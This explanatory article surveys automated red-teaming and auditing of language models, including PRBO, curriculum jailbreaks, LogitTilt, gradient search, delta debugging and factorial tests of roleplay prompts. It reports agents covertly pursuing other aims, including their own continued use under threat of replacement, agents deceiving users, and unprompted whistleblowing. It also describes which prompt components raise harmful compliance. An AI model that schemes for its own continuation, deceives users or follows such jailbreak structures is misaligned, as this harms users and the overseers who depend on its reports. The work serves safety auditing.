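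OpenAI has trained an attacker called GPT-Red through self-play, in which an attacker and a defender improve by competing with each other. The company used GPT-Red to make GPT-5.6 more resistant to prompt injections, which are hostile instructions placed in material that an agent reads. According to *GPT-Red* (2026), the attacker has had less training on multi-turn attacks and on getting models to break content rules. A model's resistance to GPT-Red is therefore weaker evidence that it will resist attacks in long conversations, where safeguards may also be less reliable.

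### A reward for behaviour that almost never occurs

Rewarding log p(y | x) requires choosing a particular reply in advance, but an auditor often cares about any reply that shows a behaviour, such as encouraging self-harm in whatever words. The auditor can instead sample replies from the target and reward the prompts whose replies a judge scores highly. When the behaviour is very rare, however, every prompt scores zero, and the investigator cannot tell which prompts come closer to working. Schwettmann's FAR.AI talk, *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, described this as the problem that led Transluce, a non-profit research lab, to develop the propensity bound (PRBO).

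This method samples replies from a modified model that shows the behaviour readily, then corrects for how unlikely the real target would be to give them. Let p(y | x) be the probability of reply y under the target and q(y | x) its probability under the modified model. A judge gives each reply a score S, which is 0 if the reply fully shows the behaviour and −100 if it does not show it at all. A positive constant λ sets how much the score counts.

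Consider the average of e^(λS) over the target's own replies:

A = Σ p(y | x) e^(λS)

The sum runs over all possible replies. If every score is 0 or −100 and λ is about 1, then e^(λS) is 1 for replies that show the behaviour and practically zero for the rest. A is then almost exactly the probability that the target shows the behaviour when given x.

Sampling from the target is a poor way to estimate A, because nearly every sample contributes nothing. But multiplying and dividing each term by q(y | x) leaves the sum unchanged:

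A = Σ q(y | x) × [p(y | x) / q(y | x)] × e^(λS)

This is now an average over replies from the modified model, in which the ratio p/q corrects for the change of model. The technique is called importance sampling. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* uses it in a related way, sampling inputs that make a rare output more likely, then reweighting them.

The last step is to take logarithms. Because the logarithm curve bends downwards, the log of an average is never smaller than the average of the logs, a fact known as Jensen's inequality. Therefore

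log A ≥ average over replies from q of [λS + log p(y | x) − log q(y | x)]

The expression in square brackets is the PRBO reward. To compute it, the auditor samples a reply from the modified model, scores it with the judge, and looks up its probability under both the modified model and the unmodified target. The average reward is a lower bound on log A, so a prompt can only have a high average reward if the unmodified target has a substantial chance of showing the behaviour.

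Suppose the target shows the behaviour once in a million replies to one prompt and once in 100,000 to another. With 64 replies to each, the auditor would have less than a 0.1% chance of seeing the behaviour at all. Now suppose the modified model always shows the behaviour, and its harmful replies occur in the same proportions as the target's. Then p/q is one in a million for every reply to the first prompt and one in 100,000 for every reply to the second. The rewards are −13.8 and −11.5, so the investigator gets a higher reward for the second prompt.

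The bound is less accurate when the modified model's wording differs from the target's. If all the modified model's replies come from a group that makes up only one in a thousand of the target's harmful replies, the reward for the first prompt falls to −20.7. That corresponds to a rate of at least one in a billion, which is correct but would be a very misleading estimate of the true rate of one in a million.

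According to Transluce's summary on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page, its investigators used PRBO on Llama 3.1, Llama 4, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek-V3. They found previously unknown behaviours, including models encouraging self-harm in reply to ordinary-seeming prompts.

A later comparison was less favourable. In *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026) trained investigators to obtain instructions for making dangerous chemicals, explosives and illegal drugs. They compared PRBO with direct training on the target's replies and with a curriculum. In the curriculum, the investigator starts against a version of the target with weakened refusals and, as it succeeds, faces versions that refuse more, ending with the original model.

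| Target model | How the investigator trained | Direct | PRBO | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | On one hard behaviour at a time | 0% | 2% | 16% |
| gpt-oss-120b | On one hard behaviour at a time | 4% | 0% | 45% |
| Gemma 4 31B | On eight behaviours together | 7% | 60% | 44% |
| gpt-oss-120b | On eight behaviours together | 56% | 63% | 54% |

Each figure is the success rate of a single attempt, where success means a perfect score from the judge. The top two rows average results over four behaviours chosen because they were hard to obtain, with reasoning turned off for Gemma. The bottom two rows use 39 behaviours that the investigator had not trained on.

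PRBO can fail, as it did in the top rows, because the mathematics guarantees only that the reward is a valid bound. The investigator still has to find good prompts, and in many of these runs it kept refusing to write any. Refusals were not the only problem, since removing them beforehand helped in only one of three runs on the explosive that Burzyński and colleagues examined more closely. Training on several behaviours may help because the investigator can apply what it learns from succeeding on easy ones to harder ones.

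The best version of the method also sampled a reply from the unmodified target and used whichever reward was higher. The method was sensitive to the value of λ. On a test behaviour, this version succeeded on 19.9% of attempts with λ at 1.1, 0.8% at 1.3, and none at 0.9. An auditor who had tried only 0.9 could easily have concluded that the target was safe.

### Steering the target's reply

Investigators and auditor agents search for better prompts. Another way to find rare failures is to search among the replies the target could give. *BLOOM-WILT (2026)* does both, building on Anthropic's auditing tool Bloom.

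Bloom starts from a short description of a behaviour and uses an auditor model to write scenarios, play the user and score the transcripts. Anthropic counts a conversation as showing the behaviour if it scores at least 7 out of 10. Bloom does not learn from one conversation to the next, so it may waste many attempts on approaches that don't work on a particular target.

BLOOM-WILT adds a method called G-PAIR, in which the auditor sees earlier conversations and their scores and revises its strategy. It also adds LogitTilt, which changes how the target's reply is sampled. At each token, LogitTilt combines the target's normal probabilities with those the same model produces when given extra instructions to show the behaviour and an opening that makes refusal less likely. It then samples from the result.

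Suppose two possible next words each have a 10% chance under the normal target, but chances of 1% and 40% with the extra instructions. If LogitTilt multiplied the two sets of probabilities, the second word would become 40 times as likely as the first. A separate rule excludes words that the normal target would almost never use. The tilted reply therefore favours words that are plausible for the normal target and lead towards the behaviour.

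BLOOM-WILT scored higher than ordinary Bloom in 30 of the 32 combinations of four small models and eight behaviours. Qwen3.5-4B's average score for encouraging self-harm rose from 51% to 100%. The results also overturned the models' previous safety rankings. A ranking from a weak search may therefore partly reflect how well the search suits each model.

Much of this improvement doesn't help an auditor looking for inhibitors, who needs to find contexts in which the model fails unaided. In the self-harm test, most of the gain came from steering the reply. LogitTilt, which does this, raised the score from 51% to 99.5% on its own, while G-PAIR alone raised it to 66%.

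*BLOOM-WILT* also checks that the replies are plausible by measuring the probability that the unsteered target gives to each token. Steered replies scored at least as well as unsteered ones. But a reply can be plausible word by word and still be of a kind that the target rarely produces. Suppose a model refuses 99.9% of the time because it nearly always begins with a refusal. Once steering gets it past the opening, every later word may be highly probable, so the average probability is high despite the very unlikely start. To find the real failure rate, the auditor should rerun the same prompt without steering and count the failures.

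### Searching with gradients

Auditors with full access to a model can also search for a prompt token by token. The best-known method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, searches for a string that maximises the probability of an agreeable opening to the reply when added to a harmful request. It exploits the same weakness as supplied openings. The method chooses which tokens to replace by using a gradient, which shows how a small change in the input would affect that probability. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* adapts this idea to choose likely replacements when searching for inputs that cause rare outputs.

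The resulting prompts are often gibberish, because the objective rewards only the effect on the target. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 possible strings of 20 tokens. Only a tiny fraction of them make sense, so a search that does not reward readability is unlikely to end at a readable string. Li and colleagues counter this by rewarding their investigator for fluent text.

Gibberish can reveal a weakness in a safeguard that a developer may want to fix, but it gives an auditor few ideas about ordinary instructions, and real users are unlikely to type it. *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026) searches for categories of user queries instead of individual strings. A good category is specific enough to cause failures reliably but broad enough to come up in real use, so it is much closer than gibberish to a hypothesis about an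 inhibitor.

### From a successful prompt to a rate and a cause

A common criticism of red-teaming is that a successful prompt shows only that a failure is possible, not how common it is or which part of the prompt caused it. Much of this criticism is fair, and automated search makes both problems worse.

Even the claim that a failure is possible depends on the judge. A search that rewards high scores will find replies that the judge has labelled wrongly, as well as real failures. *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026) used automated search to build a public catalogue of over 1,300 patterns of unexpected behaviour in six open-weight models. Its first judge for self-harm wrongly counted advice to put ice on the skin as harmful. The researchers had people review what the search found and revised the judge's instructions until its labels consistently matched the reviewers' labels.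 Checking a random sample of replies would probably not have been enough, because the search favours replies that the judge wrongly scores highly.

The frequency of a failure depends on two separate rates. If a model receives many different prompts, its overall failure rate is

Σ P(x) × P(failure | x)

where P(x) is the share of real use that consists of prompt x. P(failure | x) is the behaviour rate for that prompt. When the *WeirdChat* researchers estimated it by resampling, some behaviours appeared in 1% of replies and others appeared consistently. The search gives no information about P(x), and Schwettmann says as much about Transluce's investigators. She suggests measuring behaviour on real user data where it is available, or building realistic simulations of users.

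A failure can matter even when P(x) is low. If a prompt makes up one in ten million conversations and the model fails half the time, a billion conversations will contain about 50 failures. If each one encourages someone to harm themselves, a developer should fix the failure. An attacker who knows the prompt can also use it whenever they like, however rare it is in ordinary use.

The auditor also needs fresh samples to measure P(failure | x), because the search selects prompts that happened to produce many failures. Suppose 1,000 prompts each cause failure 5% of the time. If the auditor samples ten replies to each, about 11 or 12 prompts will produce at least three failures by chance. Reporting failure rates of 30% or more for those prompts would be a serious error, which new samples would quickly correct.

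Identifying the cause is harder, because a successful prompt usually contains several possible inhibitors. Burzyński and colleagues found that their investigators often gave the target an expert role, presented the request as teaching or academic work, and asked for thorough detail. Any of these could have lowered the refusal rate, or they may have worked only together. A feature that many successful prompts share is also not necessarily important, because an investigator may keep repeating a phrase from its first successful prompts even if the phrase does nothing.

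The best reply to the criticism is that red-teaming supplies candidate conditions, which controlled tests can then examine. In Petri's first run, for example, Anthropic noticed that some models acting as agents inside a fictional organisation tried to report apparent wrongdoing to outsiders without being asked. Anthropic considers this inappropriate for current models, which often misunderstand their situation and could leak private information, so the failure is a lack of caution.

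The researchers then varied parts of the scenario one at a time. Removing the instructions that gave the model freedom to act had the largest or nearly the largest effect in all seven models tested. In GPT-5, the average score for this behaviour fell from about 0.25 to below 0.05. Removing the leadership's involvement in the wrongdoing also lowered the scores, but by less. These tests therefore showed that the freedom to act made the models less cautious, which the original transcripts could not have established.

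In the tests, models also sometimes tried to report conduct that was explicitly harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets. Anthropic suggests that they may have been following a familiar kind of story about whistleblowers more than trying to prevent harm.

Follow-up tests of this kind can be cheap. In Karvonen and colleagues' pipeline, an agent runs 5 to 15 experiments on each unexpected behaviour, and a separate judge checks whether the results support the explanation. A full investigation costs about $1 to $2. At that price, following up all 1,300 patterns in *WeirdChat* would cost less than $3,000. *WeirdChat* does not yet explain why DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered in Russian when asked a question in English about an overcrowded lifeboat, but it suggests testing which parts of the prompt trigger such behaviours.

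Red-teaming still depends on its starting ideas, because a controlled test can reject a bad candidate but can't identify a condition that the search never proposed. An auditor with a fixed budget might therefore do better to use some of it on a wider range of seeds, real user prompts and different auditor models, even if that leaves fewer samples for each candidate at first. The most promising candidates can get more samples later.

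## Finding the cause by changing one part of the prompt

Red-teaming can find a prompt that makes a model fail, but several parts of that prompt could be the cause. Contrastive input search tests those parts one at a time. The auditor changes one part of the context, keeps the request, the sampling settings and the judge's question the same, samples new replies, and compares the behaviour rate with the rate for the original prompt. The two prompts are called a contrastive pair. If they differ only in that part, and the rates differ by more than chance would explain, the part caused the difference.

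An auditor can search for the cause by deleting parts of a failing prompt until the safety behaviour returns, or by adding parts to a safe prompt until the model fails.

### Deleting parts of a failing prompt

The obvious method, deleting each sentence in turn and measuring the rate each time, misses causes that the prompt contains twice. Suppose a system prompt tells the model in two places to keep its answers short, and either instruction is enough to stop it correcting false claims. Deleting one leaves the other in place, so neither deletion changes the rate, and the auditor wrongly concludes that neither instruction is a cause.

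Delta debugging avoids this mistake by making each successful deletion permanent. According to *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026), Zeller and Hildebrandt introduced the algorithm to find the minimal cause of a bug in a failing program. In *DDOR*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) adapted it to find out why models refuse harmless requests. Their program splits a refused prompt into blocks, removes one, and checks whether the model still refuses the rest. If it does, the program discards the block and continues with the shorter prompt. If every removal ends the refusal, the program puts the text back and tries smaller blocks.

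The remaining text S is 1-minimal, which means that

the model refuses S, but does not refuse S with any single piece removed

To find an inhibitor, an auditor reverses the test and keeps a deletion if the model still behaves unsafely. The auditor deletes text only from the context, because cutting the request would change what the user is asking for.

Suppose the context has eight sentences and the third is responsible. Removing the first four restores the refusals, so the auditor puts them back. Removing the last four makes no difference, so the auditor leaves them out. Removing the first two of the remaining four also makes no difference, so they stay out too. Removing the third sentence restores the refusals and removing the fourth does not, which leaves only the third. This takes five tests, or 150 replies at 30 per test. With 64 sentences and a single cause, the same procedure needs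 at most 12 tests.

Zhou and colleagues ran the target at temperature zero and judged one reply per test. One reply is too few for an auditor sampling at a normal temperature. If the model fails 20% of the time even without the inhibitor, a single reply has a 20% chance of making the inhibitor look irrelevant, and the search would then discard it permanently. With 30 replies and a cut-off of 15 failures, the chance of this mistake is below one in a thousand.

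Deleting arbitrary words often produces nonsense, which a model may react to. Zhou and colleagues therefore remove whole sentences first and split the text into words only when one sentence is left. In one example, a model refused to explain how to kill a Python process running in the background. The search isolated the word "kill", and the model answered when "terminate" replaced it.

The algorithm returns only one minimal cause, although a prompt may contain several. A shortened prompt can also fail for a different reason from the original. When Zhou and colleagues reworded only the isolated fragment in the full prompts, needless refusals fell by an average of 69%. Most of the fragments therefore mattered in their original setting, but many refusals remained, perhaps because the prompt contained a second trigger or the new wording preserved the first one. An auditor should also test the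 full prompt, deleting only the suspected inhibitor.

### Adding parts to a safe prompt

If deleting part of a prompt stops the model from failing, the failure on that prompt depended on that part. To test whether the part also causes failures elsewhere, the auditor adds it to other prompts that the model handles safely. If it has no effect in twenty of them, the original failure probably also depended on something else in the prompt.

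Even a short addition can change a model's answer. *Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks* (2025) describes a test that inserts a single word and checks whether the answer changes. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) added a short misleading fact to a simple maths problem that GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had both solved. The answer changed from 623 to 622 in nine of ten trials for GPT-5.5 and all ten for Gemini. When asked beforehand whether the edit would change their answer, both models answered no. Asking a model what would influence it can suggest edits to try, but researchers still need to test them.

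An auditor who doesn't suspect a particular cause can have another model propose additions to the prompt, test each one on the target model, and send the ones that fail back for revision. Zeng and colleagues do this with long agent conversations too. They choose a point in the transcript, change something there, and replay the rest with the target model. They also collect edits that should make no difference, and keep only those that leave the behaviour unchanged.

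Repeated revision tends to produce larger edits. In *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement*, Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B edit news articles so that a small classifier would assign them to a different topic. A single attempt at a minimal edit succeeded 42% of the time, and the edited articles had an average similarity of 0.71 to the originals, where 1 means the same. With feedback and several attempts, success rose to 98% but similarity fell to 0.46. An edit that rewrites half an article is poor evidence about which words mattered, so an auditor who finds a long addition that works should shorten it by deleting parts.

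### CHIVE, an automated investigation

Karvonen and colleagues' pipeline, which earlier sections mentioned without its name, is called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits). It has four steps:

1. **Sample.** The target model answers tens of thousands of prompts, 30 times each. Most come from WildChat, the collection of real chatbot conversations.
2. **Screen.** Another model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the replies and rates how unexpected the behaviour is from 1 to 5. A behaviour goes forward if it scores at least 3 and occurs in at least 30% of replies. The screening model also writes the yes-or-no question that will measure it.
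3. **Investigate.** An agent runs 5 to 15 experiments. In each one it edits the prompt and samples 30 new replies, and a separate model answers the fixed question for every reply. The agent tries to refute rival explanations as well as confirm its favourite.
4. **Verify.** A judge reads the experiments and scores from 1 to 10 how well they support the explanation. For their evaluation data, Karvonen and colleagues average five such scores and keep investigations with at least 8.

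A full investigation of this kind costs about $1.90, excluding the cost of running the target model. This includes $0.96 for the agent's experiments, $0.75 for verification and $0.20 for screening. A cheaper version with 10 replies per prompt and one verification score costs about $0.90.

The researchers turn the results into claims that a particular edit would change the behaviour. A claim counts as true if the edit changed the behaviour's rate by at least 50 percentage points and false if it changed the rate by at most 15. They discard claims that fall in between. For example, Gemma 3 27B had recommended building a chatbot on a model that can't generate text. The agent added a requirement that the chatbot reply in natural language, but Gemma kept recommending unsuitable models, so the claim that this edit would change the behaviour was false.

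These thresholds suit a test set that needs clear answers, but they are too coarse for many safety questions. If an edit really lowers a rate from 65% to 35%, two batches of 30 replies will still show a drop of 15 points or less about one time in nine. "False" therefore means that a large effect is unlikely, but a moderate one is still possible. A context that raised harmful compliance from 1% to 10% could never produce a true claim, even though a tenfold rise would matter a great deal. An auditor would need about 100 replies to each prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise.

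CHIVE's main worked example is a coding error. A user asked Gemma to explain an animation script containing a function, `randomNum`, with parameters `max` and `min`. The function picks a random whole number from 0 to `max` - 1, then adds `min`. When `max` is 10 and `min` is 2, it returns numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma said 2 to 9. Gemma made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 replies. When the agent renamed the parameters `a` and `b` and left the rest of the code alone, the mistake appeared in 1 of 30.

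Both rates are estimates from small samples. The usual method of adding and subtracting two standard errors would put the lower end of the second one below zero, which is impossible. Wilson's formula avoids this:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of replies, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

| Parameter names | Replies with the error | Rate | 95% interval |
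|---|---|---|---|
| `max`, `min` | 26 of 30 | 87% | 70% to 95% |
| `a`, `b` | 1 of 30 | 3% | 0.6% to 17% |

The drop is 83 points, and combining the two intervals gives a range of about 62 to 92 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference.

Karvonen and colleagues used the same method in the earlier case of the employee who wanted to evade safety review. They tested the system prompt without the line "direct, honest, and bold" and traced the model's help to that line. Their summary gives no counts, so the size of the effect is less clear than for the parameter names.

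Removing the line also doesn't show which part of it mattered. "Bold" might encourage the model to take risks, or "direct" might discourage it from raising objections. An auditor could replace one adjective at a time and keep the employee's request the same. If the model still helped with "clear" in place of "bold", the word "bold" would be a poor explanation for its behaviour.

### Near-miss pairs

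That last test would produce a near-miss pair, in which one wording changes the behaviour and a very similar wording does not. CHIVE and *DDOR* supply several examples:

| Behaviour | Wording that produces it | Close variant that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the wrong range for a function | `max` and `min` | `a` and `b` |
| Turns a comedy into a story of psychological decline | "I'm hooked on being accepted" | "I love being accepted" |
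| Invents a story about charity from a tabloid headline | a star gave "the Crew" more than expected | a star gave "the Fans" more than expected |
| Refuses a harmless programming question | "kill" a process | "terminate" a process |

Replacing "hooked on" with "love" leaves the prompt's length, layout and topics nearly unchanged, so little else could explain the difference in the model's behaviour. Deleting a whole sentence changes all three.

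One pair is still weak evidence about which property of the wording matters. Gemma might make its mistake because the names suggest a range, or because `max` and `min` appear together in some code it memorised. So the agent tried more names. `upper` and `lower` also triggered the error, while `multiplier` and `offset` suppressed it. This fits the first explanation and is hard to reconcile with the second.

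Near misses are just as useful for studying safety behaviours. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) links agents' deception of their users to instructions that require a fixed answer format. Removing the instructions' hints about what a file contained made no significant difference, which suggests the hints were not a cause. A good near miss would keep the format but add an option for reporting a problem. If the agents then became honest, the missing option would be a better explanation than the format, and an operator could add it without giving up machine-readable output.

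Auditors can also test variants that move progressively further from the original wording. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) does this for phrases that provoke refusals. One variant keeps every entity, event and action but uses different words, another drops one of these elements, and a third may drop several. Doing the same with an inhibitor would show how far the wording can change before the effect disappears. Developers need to know this because a fix for one exact phrase is of little use if every paraphrase also switches off the safety behaviour.

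### Other things an edit can change

Karvonen and colleagues warn that it is often hard to design an edit that isolates the suspected cause. Edits commonly change several things at once, especially when a model writes them. In *Target-Aware Curation of Hallucination Stress Tests for Large Language Models* (2026), a model rewrote prompts to make other models invent facts. Of 200 rewrites it made without feedback, 167 shortened the context and 159 removed instructions to verify the answer. Cutting source material and instructions to check it changes the task, so a rise in invented facts is weak evidence about the effect of any particular phrase.

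To catch edits that change more than one thing, someone who doesn't know the results can compare the two prompts. In *AgentPerturb* (2026), a separate model checks that the edit changed exactly one component, kept the task's goal, and left at least one way to succeed. CHIVE has a similar filter, in which a model describes the difference between the prompts without seeing its effect and flags edits that changed more than one thing. About 10% of the claims fail this check.

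Unstable outputs are harder to deal with because they can mislead an auditor even when the edit is clean. In *perturber* (2026), doubling a space could change a model's answer to a science question. Swapping easily confused words left average accuracy almost unchanged, but around 50 answers changed on each model, some from right to wrong and others from wrong to right.

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, show how changing one part of a prompt can lead to a false finding. They swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, it changed its answer to 14.1%, which was not a statistically significant difference. The 14.9% rate alone is therefore not enough to show gender bias.

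Resampling the original prompt is a necessary control, but it measures only the randomness in the model's replies. In a second set of medical questions, Yang and colleagues tested 24 combinations of edit, task and model. Fourteen had effects larger than this randomness, and 12 of the 14 were no longer significant when compared with paraphrases. Auditors should therefore compare a suspected inhibitor c with a neutral alternative c′ of similar size in the same place:

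adjusted drop = P(safe | x, c′) − P(safe | x, c)

This equals the drop caused by c minus the drop caused by c′, because the rate for the bare request x cancels out. Several neutral alternatives are better than one, since a single paraphrase may be unusual.

Comparing against neutral paraphrases can be too strict a test, because a paraphrase may change the meaning slightly and make neutral edits look more disruptive than they are. A null result therefore doesn't prove that the suspected cause has no effect. The comparison can still detect small effects. When Yang and colleagues swapped the gender in professional biographies, changing a person to female made Qwen3-32B less inclined to choose "professor" over "nurse". The log-odds fell by about 0.5, an odds ratio of roughly 0.6. This rarely changed the final answer, but the shift was detectable because its direction was consistent. An inhibitor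 should likewise weaken the safety behaviour across many requests, while instability would strengthen it in some and weaken it in others.

Testing many edits raises the risk of a false finding, so the edit that seems to have the largest effect needs retesting on a fresh batch of replies, as a successful red-teaming prompt does. CHIVE reruns its edits with new wording, and about 90% of the claims still hold.

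The auditor should compare a long edit with a long neutral one, because the amount of text changed can itself affect the answer. When Yang and colleagues increased the share of tokens changed by a paraphrase from 5% to 60%, the share of changed answers on one medical task rose from 6% to 14%. If the auditor deletes a sentence, they can replace it with an irrelevant one of the same length. For substitutions, *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) limits how much the length may change and rejects replacements that add information, such as "48 of her closest friends" for "48".

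Tone alone can affect a model's behaviour. Yang and colleagues ran 120 tests comparing gender and style edits with matched paraphrases, and only five were significant. All five involved adding expressive language, such as exclamation marks and "really", to prompts for Llama-3.1-8B. If an auditor tests the effect of a deadline by adding "We really need this now!!!" and the model becomes less careful, either the deadline or the excited tone could be responsible. To find out which, the auditor can test one version that states the deadline calmly and another that uses the same excited tone without a deadline.

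The most serious problem for a safety audit is an edit that changes whether the model ought to help, and a single word can do this. In *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026) showed models a picture of a railing at a cliff edge and asked whether it was safe to stand behind the railing, or whether it was safe to stand beyond it. A model that answers the two questions differently is behaving correctly. In the employee case, telling the model that the legal team had approved the plan would cause the same problem, because helping might then be reasonable.

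As a control, researchers can decide what the right reply to each version is before looking at any replies. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues had two people check the labels independently. Zhou and colleagues had two models rate each prompt's harmfulness from 1 to 5, and rejected a prompt if either model rated it 5 or if its average rating fell outside a set range. They rated prompts rather than replies because a reply also reflects the safety training of the model that wrote it. In an existing benchmark of supposedly harmless prompts, they found a question about disguising illicit money, which a model should refuse.

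Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues also tested whether the models had detected the danger. For pairs of pictures that differed in one small region, they asked the models a factual question about that region, such as whether a traffic light was red. The models answered correctly in 61 of the 78 cases where they called an unsafe picture safe, so most of these failures did not come from missing the hazard. For text prompts, an auditor can make the same check by asking the model to restate the request or judge its purpose, and should do so both with and without the suspected inhibitor.

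## Conditions that act only in combination

An auditor who adds parts to a safe prompt one at a time will miss any condition that works only in combination with another. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request when it is set inside a story, and refuses it when the prompt includes a strict format requirement, but complies when the prompt has both. An auditor who tests the story and the format separately sees no effect and discards both. Deleting parts of a prompt that already makes the model comply works better, because removing either part brings the refusal back, so the auditor keeps both. But the auditor has to find such a prompt first.

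### Eight versions of a roleplay prompt

Chowdhury and colleagues measured how large such joint effects can be. They wrote four roleplay prompts, set in academic threat analysis, military intelligence, a security exercise and historical research, and divided each into three parts. The persona comes before the request and gives the model a role and an assignment. The scenario presents the request as part of the story. The closing instructions set out the task, the rules and the format of the answer. Including or omitting each part gives eight versions of each prompt, with the request and the wording of the remaining parts unchanged.

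They tried all eight on 457 harmful requests from two benchmarks, always taking the model's most likely reply. The rates below are shares of requests, not of repeated replies to one request. Each rate is an average across Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B and the four roleplay prompts.

| Parts included | Gave harmful help | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 78.0% |
| Persona | 17.7% | 73.3% |
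| Scenario | 19.3% | 64.0% |
| Closing instructions | 26.4% | 64.6% |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5% | 23.6% |
| Persona and closing instructions | 50.9% | 40.3% |
| Scenario and closing instructions | 65.8% | 23.7% |
| All three | 80.2% | 4.4% |

The scenario alone adds 5.4 percentage points of harmful help and the closing instructions alone add 12.5. If the two effects simply added up, both parts together would give 31.8%. The actual figure is 65.8%, and the difference is the interaction:

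interaction = both − scenario only − closing only + neither
= 65.8 − 19.3 − 26.4 + 13.9 = 34.0 points

An auditor who tested the scenario by itself on 30 requests would almost certainly miss its importance, because the standard error of the comparison would be nearly 10 points.

The same calculation works with odds, except that separate effects multiply. The odds of harmful help are 0.161 with neither part, 0.239 with the scenario, 0.359 with the closing instructions and 1.924 with both. Separately, the two parts multiply the odds by 1.48 and 2.22, so without an interaction they would together multiply them by 3.29, for a rate of 34.7%. In fact they multiply them by 11.9. The interaction is the ratio between the two:

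(odds with both × odds with neither) / (odds with scenario × odds with closing) = 3.6

With the persona present, this interaction disappears. The same calculation gives −3.5 points and an odds ratio of 0.82, and either of the other parts alone raises harmful help by about 33 points. An auditor who studied the scenario and the closing instructions only in prompts with a persona would have concluded that they work independently.

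For refusals, even the direction of the interaction depends on the scale. With the persona present, adding the scenario lowers refusals from 73.3% to 23.6%, adding the closing instructions lowers them to 40.3%, and adding both lowers them to 4.4%. Summing the two separate drops predicts an impossible −9.4%, so the joint effect looks weaker than expected. Multiplying the odds ratios predicts 7.1%, so it looks stronger. Anyone reporting an interaction should therefore give all four rates and name the scale.

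When a fourth model, Qwen3-14B, is included, the interaction without the persona is 35.0 points (95% interval 32.9 to 37.0). That interval covers only the variation between requests. All the estimates depend on the same four roleplay prompts, and a different story could interact much less with its instructions. The study also treats each part as a single block of text, so it can't show which rule in the closing instructions mattered.

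The labels are a more serious worry. The judge marked 16% of the replies as uncertain. If all of these, and all the replies it labelled as neither refusal nor harmful help, were wrong in the way that most lowers the interaction, it could be as low as −10 points. The errors are unlikely to all fall in that direction, though judges sometimes make different mistakes on fiction than on other text. Even in that worst case, adding the scenario to the closing instructions would raise harmful help by about 10 points.

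Many conditions interact far less. In *SchemeArena*, Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents ordinary tasks and counted how often they covertly pursued some other aim. With no added conditions, the rate was 22% to 32%, depending on the model. Pressure, such as a threat of replacement, added 2 to 8 percentage points. An explicit long-term goal, such as ensuring the agent's own continued use, raised the rate to 74% to 81% in four models, and adding pressure made little further difference. The goal's effect would have been easy to find by testing one condition at a time.

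The rates themselves may be too high. When Ruan and colleagues compared their judge with human labels, it caught every case of scheming, but it must also have labelled every innocent transcript in the comparison as scheming, because its accuracy equalled its precision (the share of its scheming labels that people agreed with).

### Testing many combinations

A factorial experiment varies several conditions, called factors, together. A full factorial design, like the one for the roleplay prompts, includes every combination. It also uses replies efficiently. With 240 replies and three factors, an auditor could test a bare prompt and three single additions, comparing 60 replies with 60 others each time. Testing all eight combinations instead gives only 30 replies for each, but the auditor can estimate any factor's average effect by comparing the 120 replies that had it with the 120 that didn't.

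Detecting an interaction takes more data than detecting an average effect, because an interaction combines four uncertain rates. At the rates in the roleplay table, an auditor would need about 47 replies to each of four prompts for an 80% chance of detecting the 34-point interaction at the 5% significance level. Detecting a 10-point interaction would take about 545 replies per prompt.

The number of combinations doubles with each yes-or-no condition added. Forty conditions, a modest number for a list drawn from real system prompts and task descriptions, have about 1.1 trillion combinations, including 780 pairs and 9,880 triples. Testing each pair in its own prompt, with 30 replies per prompt, would take 23,400 replies, and testing each triple the same way would take 296,400.

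A pairwise covering design tests many pairs of conditions in each prompt. For every two conditions, at least one prompt has both, at least one has neither, and at least one has each without the other. Nine prompts are enough for 40 conditions. The first prompt contains none of them. Each condition then appears in five of the other eight prompts, and no two conditions have the same five. Any two sets of five prompts chosen from eight must overlap, so every two conditions share a prompt. Because the sets are the same size but not identical, each condition also appears without the other. There are 56 ways to choose five prompts from eight, which is enough for all 40 conditions.

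However, these nine prompts would make a poor audit because a typical one would contain 25 conditions. Some of these might contradict each other, and one that makes the model more cautious could hide the effect of the rest. If the auditor allows only five conditions in a prompt, each prompt contains ten pairs, and covering all 780 pairs takes at least 78 prompts, which is still only a tenth of the number needed to test each pair separately.

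Covering designs come from software testing, where the evidence for them is good. According to *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026), software failures typically involve one or two parameters and generally fewer than six. The approach assumes that most failures need only a few conditions, according to *TestifAI* (2026), which tests deep-learning systems. The roleplay results partly support that assumption for language models, since any two of the three parts were enough to raise the rate of harmful help to at least 50%.

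*M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) reports less encouraging results for models that answer questions about images. Wan and Wang degraded the images, for example by blurring them, and altered the questions, for example by adding typing errors. They ran 40 tests with one change and 400 that combined an image change with a text change. Two Qwen models failed at least one combined test on 26% and 29% of the questions they had answered correctly in every single-change test. This is partly because there were 400 combined tests and only 40 single-change tests, but the failures were not random noise, since about 90% of them recurred when the researchers reran the tests.

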